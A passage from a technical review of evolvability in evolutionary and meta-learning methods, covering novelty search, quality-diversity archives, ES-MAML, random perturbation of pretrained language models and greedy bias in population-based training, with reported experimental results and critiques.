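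Katona acknowledges that the algorithms in the thesis are "very sensitive to the choice of this function" and that it is not obvious how to choose it for a new task. Even when one choice works, the user cannot easily tell whether another would have worked much better. Katona proposes letting a program learn candidate descriptions from recorded behaviour and then testing which helps the search most. Testing each description naively would increase the computation by several orders of magnitude.

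### Larger traps

Katona and colleagues expect QE-ES to fail if the trap is big enough. The method compares each offspring only with others of its generation and keeps no record of where earlier offspring went, so the pressure to spread out stays the same however long the search has been stuck. In methods that reward behaviours never seen before, the pressure to leave the trap grows as the places inside it stop being new.

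The boxes in the experiment were small compared with how far the robots can walk. If Ant's box is four metres square, no two points inside it are more than 5.7 metres apart, so an offspring in the box has a squared distance from the average of at most 32. One that escapes and finishes 20 metres from the average has a squared distance of 400, so it stands out clearly. In a box 40 metres wide, offspring could scatter just as widely without leaving, and escaping would give them no advantage until they had walked far past the walls.

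This would be easy to test by enlarging the box in steps until QE-ES fails. The experiment used two box sizes, each with a different robot, so the results do not show how the chance of escape changes with size.

### Combining evolvability with an archive

Katona later added evolvability to MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. Katona hoped that searching for high scores, variety and evolvability together would find useful intermediate steps that searching for only one or two would miss. Some versions used evolvability to decide which candidates to keep, others used it to change the weights, and some did both. Katona tested ten versions, eight with evolvability and two without, on the Brax Ant and Humanoid, using 50 million episodes per run.

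The thesis compared the versions on five measures for each robot, including the best score and the share of cells filled. The best version with evolvability beat the best version without it in nine of the ten comparisons. But eight of the ten versions included evolvability, so if all ten were equally good, one of those eight would come out best about eight times out of ten by luck. Which version did best also varied by robot and measure. The thesis concludes that the improvements were neither consistent nor transformational.

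### Does the evolvability transfer?

Katona and colleagues leave open whether evolvability learned in one environment is useful in another, or for behaviours the search did not reward. The answer matters to users who expect a series of tasks, but not to those who only need to get past one obstacle.

One could test this by taking the central individuals from equally long runs of ES, Evolvability ES and QE-ES, and training them all with standard ES on a task that none had seen, such as walking round an obstacle of a different shape. If those from QE-ES learned faster than both the others, combining the two aims would have produced something more than variety or practice at walking. Katona suggests going further and using an environment with many distinct tasks, because a search in a single environment cannot separate changes that help in general from those that help only there.

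## Rewarding novelty and diversity instead

Quality Evolvability ES got robots out of a trap by rewarding offspring that ended up far from one another. Rewarding each candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates takes less computation, because it needs no test offspring. If this also leads to evolvable candidates, or gets a search out of a dead end without producing them, there is less reason to measure evolvability.

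Novelty, diversity and evolvability are easy to confuse. Suppose robots explore a field divided into 100 squares. A robot that stops in an unvisited square is novel, even if all its offspring stop there too. A collection of 100 robots, one per square, is diverse, even if every robot's offspring stop in the same square as their parent. An evolvable robot has offspring that stop in many different squares, though it may stop where hundreds of others have.

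### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that on a deceptive task the score can keep a search from reaching the goal. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the score. It keeps an archive of past behaviours and selects the candidates with the highest novelty,

N(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(x), bᵢ),

where b(x) is the candidate's behaviour and the sum runs over the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population.

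Suppose robots walk along a track with a wall at 3 metres, k is 2, and earlier robots stopped at 0, 3, 3 and 3 metres. Another robot that stops at the wall has a novelty of 0. One that walks backwards to −2 is 2 metres from its nearest neighbour and 5 from the next, so its novelty is 3.5. Once two robots at −2 are in the archive, a third that stops there has a novelty of 0, so the reward for the same behaviour changes during the search even though the task stays fixed.

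### Why evolvable lineages might spread

*Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) explains how evolvability could rise without any pressure to perform well. In the paper's simplest model, an organism's niche is a square on a grid, and its evolvability is the probability that mutation moves it to a neighbouring square in a given generation. Over 1,000 generations, a lineage with a probability of 5% makes about 50 random moves and typically ends up about 7 squares from the start. A lineage with a probability of 10% typically ends up about 10 squares away. The outer squares therefore fill mainly with evolvable organisms.

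Random drift alone changes only where the evolvable organisms are. In a population of 40,000, it raised average evolvability per niche but not the average over all organisms. The overall average did rise when each niche held at most five organisms and every organism had two offspring. Offspring that entered a full niche died, while those that founded a new one could multiply. Limiting niche capacity raises overall evolvability only if offspring inherit evolvability and empty niches remain.

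The effect also appeared in neural networks that steered robots through a maze. Grouping the robots into niches by final position produced significantly more evolvable networks than assigning them to niches at random.

Experiments with novelty search gave mixed results. In *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation* (2011), Lehman and Stanley found that it produced more evolvable networks than fitness-only search in a maze. With a two-legged robot, it performed better than fitness-only search, but its networks were no more evolvable. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to how easily a small mutation can make a walker fall, which may leave all the offspring of a good walker near the start. When the networks could also evolve how they mutated, evolvability increased under novelty search. It decreased under fitness-only search, much as steps shrink on ridges.

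### What happens when there is nowhere new to go

A robot in a closed maze eventually runs out of new places to reach. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) tested whether novelty search still favours evolvable candidates once nothing new is left to find. They used a maze, a robotic arm that pushes a ball, and an artificial problem with two parameters.

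They divided the possible outcomes into cells and measured two properties of a candidate's offspring. Reachability is the share of cells that at least one offspring reaches. Uniformity is how evenly the offspring are spread over the cells they reach. Uniformity means little on its own, since offspring that all land in one cell have perfect uniformity.

In the maze and arm tasks, each search kept 100 candidates and made 200 offspring per generation for 1,000 generations. To measure evolvability, the researchers made 5,000 extra offspring per candidate that the search did not use. Individual candidates from novelty search had significantly higher reachability and uniformity than those from fitness-only search or random selection, and the difference lasted long after the search had covered the space.

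Doncieux and colleagues attribute this to the changing archive. When many recent candidates have stopped in one part of the maze, other parts become relatively novel again, and the lineages that survive are those that can reach them in few mutations. Candidates were indeed younger under novelty search than under the other methods, and their behaviour differed more from their parents'.

Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the search rewarded candidates for ending up outside the region already explored, or as near its edge as possible. Evolvability sometimes rose at first, but it fell once candidates had reached the boundary, because those whose offspring also stayed there had an advantage. In the second, the researchers restarted novelty search from random networks but kept the old set of behaviours for comparison and never updated it. Evolvability stayed low, but recovered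 quickly when they let the set change.

But the mechanism works only if enough offspring survive the journey. Doncieux and colleagues cite contrary results from mazes with narrow corridors, where the population was only 25. They suggest that most of those robots may have crashed near the start.

An individual that differs greatly from its parent also may not have varied offspring. Gašperov and Đurasević tested the link between the two on an arm that moves a block. At each of 50 steps, they made 30 offspring of one parent and chose the next parent from the most novel offspring, from a larger share of them, or at random. Stronger selection for novelty correlated with more varied offspring at the end (rank correlation 0.71), while random choice reduced the variety.

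They also compared four ways of calculating novelty. The one based on how crowded a region is gave the highest average evolvability, but it was significantly better only than the one based on distance from ancestors (p = 0.040). The study didn't test fitness-only search or direct selection for evolvability, so its evidence favors novelty only over random choice. In experiments by Mengistu and colleagues, direct selection produced more varied offspring than novelty search but took far more computation.

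### Evolution strategies that seek novelty

In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) applied novelty search to networks as large as the Humanoid networks. Their first method, NS-ES, keeps several central individuals and one shared archive. Each generation runs as follows.

1. Choose one central individual, with a probability proportional to its novelty.
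2. Make its offspring, run them, and calculate each one's novelty relative to the archive.
3. Update the central individual as in standard ES, with novelty in place of the score.
4. Add the behaviour of the updated central individual to the archive.

This raises the average novelty of the offspring but not their variety. Offspring that all end up in one new place do as well as offspring scattered over many equally new places.

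Two other versions also use the score. NSR-ES weights each random vector by the average of the offspring's score and its novelty, after converting both to ranks. NSRA-ES uses

w · score + (1 − w) · novelty,

and adjusts w during the run. It starts at w = 1, which rewards the score alone. If the best score has not improved for 50 generations, w falls by 0.05. Each new best score raises w by 0.05, up to the maximum of 1.

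The team tested these methods on the MuJoCo Humanoid, with five central individuals, 10,000 offspring per generation and final position as the behaviour characterisation. One task was to walk in any direction. The other scored the distance walked forwards, with a three-sided box blocking the way. Katona and colleagues later reused this box. The table shows the median, over ten runs, of the best score found.

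| Method | What it rewards | Walking, no box | Walking past the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ES | Score | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | Novelty | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | Both equally | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | Score, then more novelty if progress stops | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

Standard ES got stuck in the box in every run. NSRA-ES did significantly better than every other method when the box was present, and did not differ significantly from standard ES without it. All methods ran for the same number of generations.

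This is closer to a test of rescuing a stalled search than the Quality Evolvability ES experiment, where each run used the same rule throughout. Like standard ES, NSRA-ES first learned to walk into the box, but it got out after the weight on novelty had grown. However, NSRA-ES had five central individuals, and those stuck at the wall filled the archive with behaviours from inside the box, which encouraged the others to go elsewhere. The lineage that succeeded may not have been one that had trained for a long time to push against the wall. Standard ES had only one lineage, and Conti and colleagues did not separate the effect of having several from the effect of novelty.

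How quickly NSRA-ES adjusts w can determine how well it performs. In the Atari game Seaquest, standard ES learned to stay at the bottom of the sea shooting fish and never surface for air, and its median score was 960. NSR-ES learned to surface and scored 2,330. NSRA-ES also stayed at 960, because runs lasted 200 generations and w could fall only four times, to 0.8. When the researchers let w change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did as well as NSR-ES.

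NSRA-ES had a higher median score than standard ES in eight of 12 Atari games, with five runs per game. NSR-ES scored higher than standard ES in all five games where the team had seen standard ES get stuck, but lower or the same in the other seven. In Zaxxon, for example, NSR-ES scored 6,723 and standard ES scored 9,885.

Novelty alone also seems to become less efficient for larger networks. In *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, Lorenc (2025) trained a network with 166,144 weights and a transformer with 825,098 on Humanoid without a box. Under NS-ES, the transformer began to improve much later than the smaller network, even with four times as many offspring per generation. Under NSR-ES, the transformer learned to walk about as far as it did under standard ES.

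### Keeping weaker candidates

Quality-diversity methods look for a collection of candidates that behave differently, each of which performs well compared with others that behave similarly. MAP-Elites groups similar behaviours into cells and keeps the best robot from each cell in an archive. If one robot scores 3 at the back wall of a box and another scores −2 beside the box, both stay in the archive because they are in different cells. The search usually picks parents at random from the whole archive, so the robot beside the box is as likely to be a parent as the highest-scoring robot, and one of its offspring may find the way round.

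A drawback of MAP-Elites is that it spreads its effort across all filled cells. With 1,000 filled cells, only one offspring in 1,000 comes from any given candidate. But a fragile candidate remains available as a parent until a better one replaces it. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites may therefore cope better than novelty search with tasks such as two-legged walking, where most mutations are harmful.

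Once every niche is full, lineages that spread quickly lose the advantage of reaching empty niches first. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, reopened niches by repeatedly removing every candidate outside five randomly chosen ones. This selects indirectly for lineages that spread, because they are more likely to occupy a surviving niche. A lineage in 40 of 400 niches has about a 41% chance of occupying at least one of the five survivors, while a lineage in four niches has about a 5% chance.

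They tested this on a wheeled robot in a maze and a two-legged walker, with 60 runs per condition. Populations became significantly more evolvable with extinctions than without, whether the extinctions came every 300, 600 or 900 generations or at random intervals. The evidence for better task performance is weaker. Only extinctions every 600 generations significantly improved performance in both tasks, although populations without extinctions never did significantly better. The networks could evolve their own mutation rates, so larger mutations may explain part of the higher evolvability.

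### When to reward novelty

NSRA-ES starts by rewarding the score and turns to novelty only when progress stops. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *Selecting for Selection*, search automatically for the best timing. Their method, Sel4Sel, uses a small neural network to select which candidates survive, based on inputs including each candidate's fitness, age and novelty, and the number of generations so far. An outer evolution strategy adjusts this network to raise the population's average fitness at the end of a complete run.

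The candidates were strings of 16 bits, and novelty was the number of bits in which a string differed from its nearest neighbours in the population. In the easy task, fitness rose with the number of ones. In the random task, each string's fitness was unrelated to that of any other string. The deceptive task rewarded matching blocks of bits at several scales, which created many local peaks. The maximum fitness was 32 in each task.

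| Task | Average final fitness, learned rule | Fitness-only selection | Novelty-only selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.0 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| Random | 31.7 | 22.7 | 2.2 |
| Deceptive | 32.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |

On the deceptive task, the correlation between a candidate's novelty and its rating by the learned rule was 0.92 in the first generation, 0.46 in generation 500 and −0.92 in generation 1,000. The rating's correlation with fitness rose from zero to 0.28 and then to 0.97. The random task showed a similar change. On the easy task, the learned rule never favoured novelty. Most fit strings were alike late in the search, so the negative values there do not necessarily mean that the rule penalised novelty.

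The result supports exploring first on deceptive tasks, but these tasks are unusually easy to explore. There are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits, and each run produced 100,000 offspring, so checking every string would have taken less work. Learning the rule took up to 200,000 further runs. Frans and colleagues also did not compare the learned rule with a simple hand-written switch from novelty to fitness, which might have done as well.

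Starting with novelty makes sense if earlier runs on similar tasks have shown that the score is misleading. Without that evidence, the NSRA-ES rule is the better choice because it has little downside if the score turns out to be reliable.

### Predicting which offspring will last

A quality-diversity search could also try to pick parents that are likely to have useful descendants. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, studied how the choice of behaviour characterisation affects a search, and defined a candidate's potential as the probability distribution of its future descendants' fitness. Selecting parents by their potential is circular because it requires already knowing how fit their descendants will be, so a practical rule has to use a measure that takes less computation.

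In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in Dominated Novelty Search, a quality-diversity method from 2025 that needs no fixed cells. It ranks each candidate by its average distance to the three most similar candidates that score at least as well. A weak robot survives if no better robot behaves like it. The method re-ranks the whole archive every generation, so a candidate can lose its place in any generation.

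They used a simulated arm, Ant and a two-legged walker, and recorded whether offspring entered the archive and whether they were still there 1,000 generations later. The same signal often had opposite relationships with these two outcomes. In an archive of 1,024 candidates, parents with longer lineages were less likely to have offspring that entered but more likely to have offspring that lasted. On Ant, with an archive of 4,096 candidates, a parent whose offspring lasted had a longer lineage than a parent whose offspring did not in about 70% of comparisons.

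Using these signals to choose parents did not help. On Ant, the QD-score, which sums the quality of the different kinds of behaviour found, was 3.156 million with random choice of parents, 3.130 million when the search favoured long lineages and 3.125 million when it favoured short ones. These differences are within the variation between runs. A moderate preference for high-scoring parents made no difference either. A strong preference cut the QD-score by 44% in an archive with 1,024 places and by 64% in one with 4,096. In the larger archive, the share of behaviours covered fell from nearly all to about half, while the best score hardly changed.

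A correct prediction that offspring will last can be useless for selection, because choosing parents based on it changes the competition. If offspring last in a part of the archive with little competition, sending many more there makes them compete with one another. A candidate can also keep its place for 1,000 generations without producing a descendant that improves on it. Calamita and colleagues did not test whether the lasting offspring were better starting points for further search.

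Some older methods favour parents whose earlier offspring entered the archive or survived. In the new experiments, these records predicted entry into the archive, but a newcomer has no record, so a search that relies on such records may neglect it.

### When the cheaper methods are enough

Someone who only needs to get a search past an obstacle can start by rewarding novelty or keeping a diverse archive. Both work best when a few numbers describe the behaviours that matter and most mutations leave the candidate working. The maze used by Mengistu and colleagues was such a task, and novelty search solved it without any test offspring.

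Selecting for novelty doesn't help if behaviours can differ in too many irrelevant ways. If two numbers describe a behaviour and each is divided into ten intervals, there are 100 kinds of behaviour. With ten such numbers there are 10 billion, and a search can keep finding new combinations without getting closer to anything useful. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot whose behaviour is described by its final orientation. The robot could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot. On the easy bitstring task, selecting for novelty reached no higher fitness than random drift. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, standard ES and all three novelty-seeking versions had a median score of zero.

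Adding the score to novelty removes much of this waste, if the score eventually distinguishes useful novelty from the rest. The case for selecting directly for evolvability is stronger when the user wants a single candidate from which mutation can reach many behaviours, because a diverse archive may not contain one. The published results do not settle which approach is better for escaping traps, because Katona and colleagues compared Quality Evolvability ES only with standard ES, and the novelty-seeking versions were tested on the box in a different simulator.

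## Starting weights from which a network adapts quickly

If a network will face a series of new tasks, how well it does on each after a little training may matter more than how varied its offspring are. Meta-learning, the study of how to make learning faster, offers a way to select for this directly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method, MAML, which works with any model that learns by gradient steps.

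MAML needs a collection of training tasks. If F_T(θ) is the score of weights θ on task T, it repeats two nested steps.

1. Inner step: for each task in a batch, start from the shared weights θ and take one gradient step towards a better score, θ_T = θ + α∇F_T(θ).
2. Outer step: score each adapted network on its own task, and move θ in the direction that raises the average of F_T(θ_T). Then discard the adapted networks.

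Suppose a robot will have to walk either left or right. One network already walks right, and scores 9 on walking right and −9 on walking left. After one update for the required direction, it scores 10 on right or −6 on left, an average of 2. A second network stands still and scores 0 on both tasks, but one update for either direction raises its score on that task to 7. Both networks average 0 before the update, but the second ranks higher under MAML because its average after the update is higher.

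The outer step has to account for how a change in θ would change the update itself. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is

(I + α∇²F_T(θ)) · ∇F_T(θ_T),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²F_T is the matrix of second derivatives. Finn and colleagues report that MAML substantially outperformed direct pretraining as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

### ES-MAML

Second derivatives are hard to estimate from noisy episodes, and the original MAML code estimated them incorrectly for reinforcement learning. Song, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *ES-MAML*, avoid them by using ES for the outer step. Their objective is

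J(θ) = E[F_T(U(θ + σε, T))],

where U is the adaptation operator, any procedure that takes starting weights and a task and returns adapted weights. In the standard version, each generation runs as follows.

1. Make n offspring θ + σεᵢ and give each one a task.
2. Mutate each offspring K times, run the mutants on the task, and use their scores to take one ES step from that offspring.
3. Run the adapted network and record its score vᵢ.
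4. Update the central individual as in standard ES, with vᵢ in place of the offspring's own score.

With few episodes, step 2 gives a noisy update, so vᵢ is a biased estimate of the score after an exact gradient step. The bias may not be a disadvantage, because anyone who uses the weights later will also have to adapt them with a limited number of episodes.

Song and colleagues also tried two other operators. One still estimates a gradient but chooses the K mutations to be unlike one another, which makes the estimate less noisy. The other replaces the gradient step with hill climbing, which repeatedly mutates the best network found so far and keeps any improvement. With hill climbing, ES-MAML selects directly for evolvability, because it scores a candidate on each task by the best descendant that a short search can find.

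The choice of operator mattered most when rewards were sparse. In one task, an agent on a square had to find which corner gave a reward, and could detect the reward only from nearby. The standard operator succeeded with K = 20 but did worse with K = 10 or K = 5. Both alternatives improved exploration. When wrong corners carried a heavy penalty, only hill climbing still worked well, because it never accepts a lower score.

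Song and colleagues compared ES-MAML with MAML based on policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of a network's actions. They ran each method three times on simulated robots (Half-Cheetah, Ant, Walker2d and a swimming robot). ES-MAML did as well or better when the robot had to move either forwards or backwards, but policy gradients generally did better when it had to match a target speed. With few adaptation episodes, some policy-gradient runs failed badly, while ES-MAML was relatively stable. ES-MAML also trained linear networks, which have no hidden layer, faster than deeper ones.

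This method needs at least K + 1 episodes per offspring for each task, or 21 at the default K = 20, whereas standard ES needs one. With 150 offspring and two tasks, that makes 6,300 episodes per generation instead of 300, not counting evaluations of the central individual. Evolvability ES doesn't need these extra episodes, though its robot experiments used far more offspring per generation.

Song and colleagues argue that the two methods have little in common besides their names, because Evolvability ES maximises variety and ES-MAML maximises performance after adaptation. But maximising performance after adaptation can also produce variety. In another of their tasks, an agent had to find a target on a plane. ES-MAML arrived at weights whose mutants each moved in a different direction, so the target could be located from their total scores. MAML with policy gradients could use the reward at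 every step, and it arrived at a network that made many tiny movements in different directions.

### Evolvability ES against MAML on Half-Cheetah

Gajewski and colleagues see a close connection between MAML and evolvability, and they compared Evolvability ES with policy-gradient MAML on Half-Cheetah. They trained MAML on two equally likely tasks, running left and running right. To test Evolvability ES, they mutated the central individual 40 times, picked the mutant that ran furthest in the required direction, and evaluated it ten more times. To test MAML, they ran its network many times in parallel and made one policy-gradient update.

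Over 12 runs, the entropy version of Evolvability ES produced networks that ran significantly further after adaptation than those from MAML (p < 0.005) or the variance version (p < 0.05). The variance version did not differ significantly from MAML (p > 0.1).

This shows that Evolvability ES can compete with MAML, but it compares two whole procedures that used different information. MAML used the tasks during training, with a reward at every time step. Evolvability ES used only each robot's final position. The test also suited Evolvability ES well. About half of its offspring already ran each way, so around 20 of the 40 mutants went in the required direction and the search could take the best of them. If the task had been to stop halfway, few of those offspring would have been close, whereas MAML could have been trained for that task too.

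Gajewski and colleagues also applied the same random mutations to the MAML networks. The mutants ended up closer to the start and closer together than the offspring from Evolvability ES (p < 0.00005 for both), and mutations a quarter of the size gave similar results. Weights that respond well to a gradient step can therefore respond poorly to random mutation. Applying a policy-gradient update to the Evolvability ES weights would show whether the advantage came from the weights or from picking the best of 40.

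### Pretrained weights that nobody selected for evolvability

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Developers do not normally choose the resulting weights for how they respond to mutation, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that many mutations of a large pretrained model make it better at particular tasks. They conclude that "pretraining is implicitly finding a MAML-like init", meaning starting weights like those MAML searches for.

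They added normally distributed noise with σ = 0.001 to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models and measured the share of mutants that scored at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this share rose from 0% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, to 64% for the largest, with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

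These percentages overstate how common real improvements are. A mutation that merely changed which questions the model happened to get right would match or beat the original about half the time. Much of the rise could therefore mean that mutations do less damage in large models. A rough calculation points the same way. For a smooth score and small σ, the effect of a mutation is

F(θ + σε) − F(θ) ≈ σGz + (σ²/2)S,

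where G is the steepness of the slope, z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and S is the sum of the second derivatives. The share of mutants that improve is then Φ(σS/(2G)), where Φ(x) is the probability that z is below x. If curvature costs twice as much as the typical gain from the slope, only 2% of mutants improve. If the surroundings have no net curvature, half do.

Other measurements show that some of the improvements are real. The share of mutants that improved by at least a given margin, such as 5%, also rose with model size. When Gan and Isola picked the best mutant using training questions, it performed substantially better than the original on separate test questions.

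The mutants also had different strengths. Across seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, mutants' ranks on different tasks were less correlated in larger models. The low correlations could partly reflect noise, if mutations hardly affect a large model's true ability. Some of the gains were superficial. On GSM8K, with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from putting correct answers into the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

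#### Random search against training

To see whether such mutations are useful, Gan and Isola tried a simple search called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 mutants of the pretrained model, scores them on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and decides each answer by a vote among them. It doesn't mutate the mutants further, so there is only one generation.

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with standard ES and with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods for language models. All methods had the same computing budget for training. Qiu and colleagues had tested several of the same models on Countdown in an earlier study of ES fine-tuning. The table shows percentages of correct answers. The first figure in each pair comes from that earlier study and the second from Gan and Isola.

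| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 14.8 | 0.5 / 13.0 | 14.4 / 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 / 6.7 | 14.2 / 27.0 | 14.8 / 27.5 | 37.3 / 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 / 10.0 | 20.1 / 35.3 | 32.5 / 32.6 | 60.5 / 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 / 10.8 | 42.8 / 9.9 | 51.3 / 10.0 | 61.2 / 60.3 | 63.6 |

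The ES results agree fairly well between the studies, which share an author, but the reinforcement learning results do not. In one study, PPO failed completely on the smallest model but produced a large gain on Llama. In the other, it matched ES on the smallest model but produced no gain on Llama. So the evidence that random search can match ES is stronger than the evidence that either method beats reinforcement learning.

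RandOpt also has an advantage in this table, because 50 models vote on each answer while the other methods answer once. When ES also had 50 votes, it beat RandOpt on GSM8K for all six models tested, usually by about a point, while RandOpt won on Countdown for four of the six. Training one model on the answers of the 50 removes most of the extra computation that voting requires. For the 3-billion Qwen model on GSM8K, the model trained this way scored 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 79.8% for the original model.

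RandOpt can improve a model even when few of its mutants are good. It raised the smallest Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 39.9% to 54.1%, although almost no mutant of that model had matched the original in the earlier measurement. Voting among repeated answers from the original model reached only 41.0%, so the mutants must have contributed to the gain, perhaps because they made different mistakes.

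#### How many offspring ES needs

The ES experiments provide further evidence that pretrained weights are easy to improve. Qiu and colleagues tuned models with billions of weights using 30 offspring per generation, whereas the robot experiments used 10,000 offspring for networks with fewer than 200,000 weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that so few offspring may be enough because fine-tuning depends on relatively few of the billions of possible directions.

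Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made evolution strategies (ES) much faster on graphics processors by building each mutation of a weight matrix from two thin matrices, which need far less memory. When they trained networks from scratch on 16 control tasks, their method did better than ordinary ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

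Sarkar and colleagues then trained a small language model from random weights with between two and 1,048,576 offspring per generation. Two offspring did far worse than large populations. The largest population reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a different type of network trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, but it took about 180 times as many processor hours. The contrast with the 30 offspring used for fine-tuning suggests that a network that has already been trained may need fewer offspring. However, the models and tasks also differed, and Sarkar and colleagues used large populations for fine-tuning too, because their method reduced the computation these require.

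### Whether explicit selection would still help

Selecting explicitly for evolvability may add little if improving mutations are already common around pretrained weights. If nearly every well-pretrained model had many good neighbours, the models would differ little in evolvability, as cattle do when a trait depends on 1,000 genes. Gan and Isola also cite image classification work from 2020 in which a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network could outperform elaborate meta-learning methods.

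A model's earlier training seems to matter more than its size alone. RandOpt achieved almost nothing with untrained networks of any size, and it failed to improve GPT-2, a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion weights. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. None of its mutants fitted a test curve well without pretraining, but some did after pretraining on waves, straight lines and other shapes. A network pretrained only on straight lines predicted lines almost perfectly, but its mutants showed little variety. Training on varied tasks may therefore select for evolvability indirectly, while training on one task may produce a network that does that task well but is hard to adapt.

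The argument is weaker for tasks that need a new skill. Gains from RandOpt levelled off as the number of mutants and the size of the model increased, and Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require searching far from the pretrained weights. Mutations that improve the model may be rare there, and two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how much their descendants can improve. The argument also does not apply to a robot controller that starts from random weights, because it has had no comparable pretraining.

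The idea that explicit selection adds least where good mutations are common is still an inference, because none of these experiments compared pretrained weights with weights also selected for evolvability. A direct test would start from several pretrained models of different sizes. One copy of each would get extra training with ES-MAML or Evolvability ES, and another would get the same amount of ordinary pretraining. Both would then go through the same short search on unfamiliar tasks. If the inference is right, selecting for evolvability should help less when a larger share of mutations improve the original model.

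## Selecting training runs by their rate of improvement

A network's score partway through training can be a poor guide to its final score, which also depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Good schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training and then cut it, but finding such a schedule by hand can take many runs.

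*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) introduced population-based training (PBT), which searches for a hyperparameter schedule while the networks train.

1. Train a population of networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. After a fixed number of training steps, score every network on the task.
3. Replace each network in the bottom 20% with a copy of a random one from the top 20%, including its hyperparameters.
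4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continue training.

The mutated copies are the offspring, though ordinary training changes their weights. The horizon is the interval between selections.

PBT beat random search, in which every network keeps the hyperparameters it started with, on three groups of games. In English-to-German translation, it scored 22.65 on a standard measure, compared with 22.30 for a heavily tuned schedule. Under PBT, the learning rate started low, rose a thousandfold and then decayed, much as in the hand-tuned schedule. But Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that PBT is "inherently greedy", because it selects networks by their current scores.

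### Why greedy selection cuts the learning rate too early

Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so its direction is partly noise. At a high learning rate, this noise keeps the weights jumping around a good setting. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which improves the score almost at once. But it also slows progress in directions where the weights still have far to go.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this conflict on a noisy quadratic problem. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is a bowl that curves more steeply in some directions than in others. In a direction with curvature h, let A be the expected squared distance from the best value. One plain gradient step with learning rate α changes it to

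(1 − αh)²A + α²h²s²,

where s² is the variance of the noise. The first term describes progress towards the best value, and the second describes the disturbance that noise adds. The expected loss above its minimum is half the sum of h · A over all directions.

Suppose there are only two directions, a steep one with h = 1 and s² = 1, and a gentle one with h = 0.01 and no noise. After some training at a learning rate of α = 0.5, the steep direction contributes 0.17 to the loss and the gentle one contributes 1.00. One network then keeps this learning rate, and another cuts it to 0.05. The network with the lower learning rate is ahead after 10 steps, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.07, but behind after 20 steps, at 1.01 against 0.98, and far behind after 200 steps, at 0.83 against 0.30.

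The low rate therefore spreads if selection takes place every 10 steps. Mutation is unlikely to undo the damage, because a copy that returned to a rate of 0.5 would bring back the noise and have a loss of 1.06 at the next selection, compared with 1.01 for a copy that stayed at 0.05.

The table shows what happens if the search tries both rates from the same weights in every interval and continues from the better network.

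| Steps between selections | When the search switches to the low rate | Loss after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At the start | 0.83 |
| 20 | After 20 steps | 0.70 |
| 50 | After 100 steps | 0.34 |
| 100 | Never | 0.30 |

Keeping the high rate for 180 steps and the low rate for the last 20 would give a loss of 0.19. Longer intervals make selection less greedy, but they also make the schedule too coarse to include a brief drop in the rate at the end.

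Wu and colleagues studied a larger problem with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, and also adjusted momentum, the tendency of training to keep moving in its recent direction. A greedy schedule, which minimised the loss after the next step, ended at a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed settings. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it.

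The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. If there is only one direction, or all directions are alike, the best learning rate for plain gradient descent at each step is

α = A / (h(A + s²)),

however long training will last. There is then no slower direction whose progress a low rate could sacrifice. Larger batches, which reduce noise, or training methods that even out the curvature might therefore make greedy selection safer.

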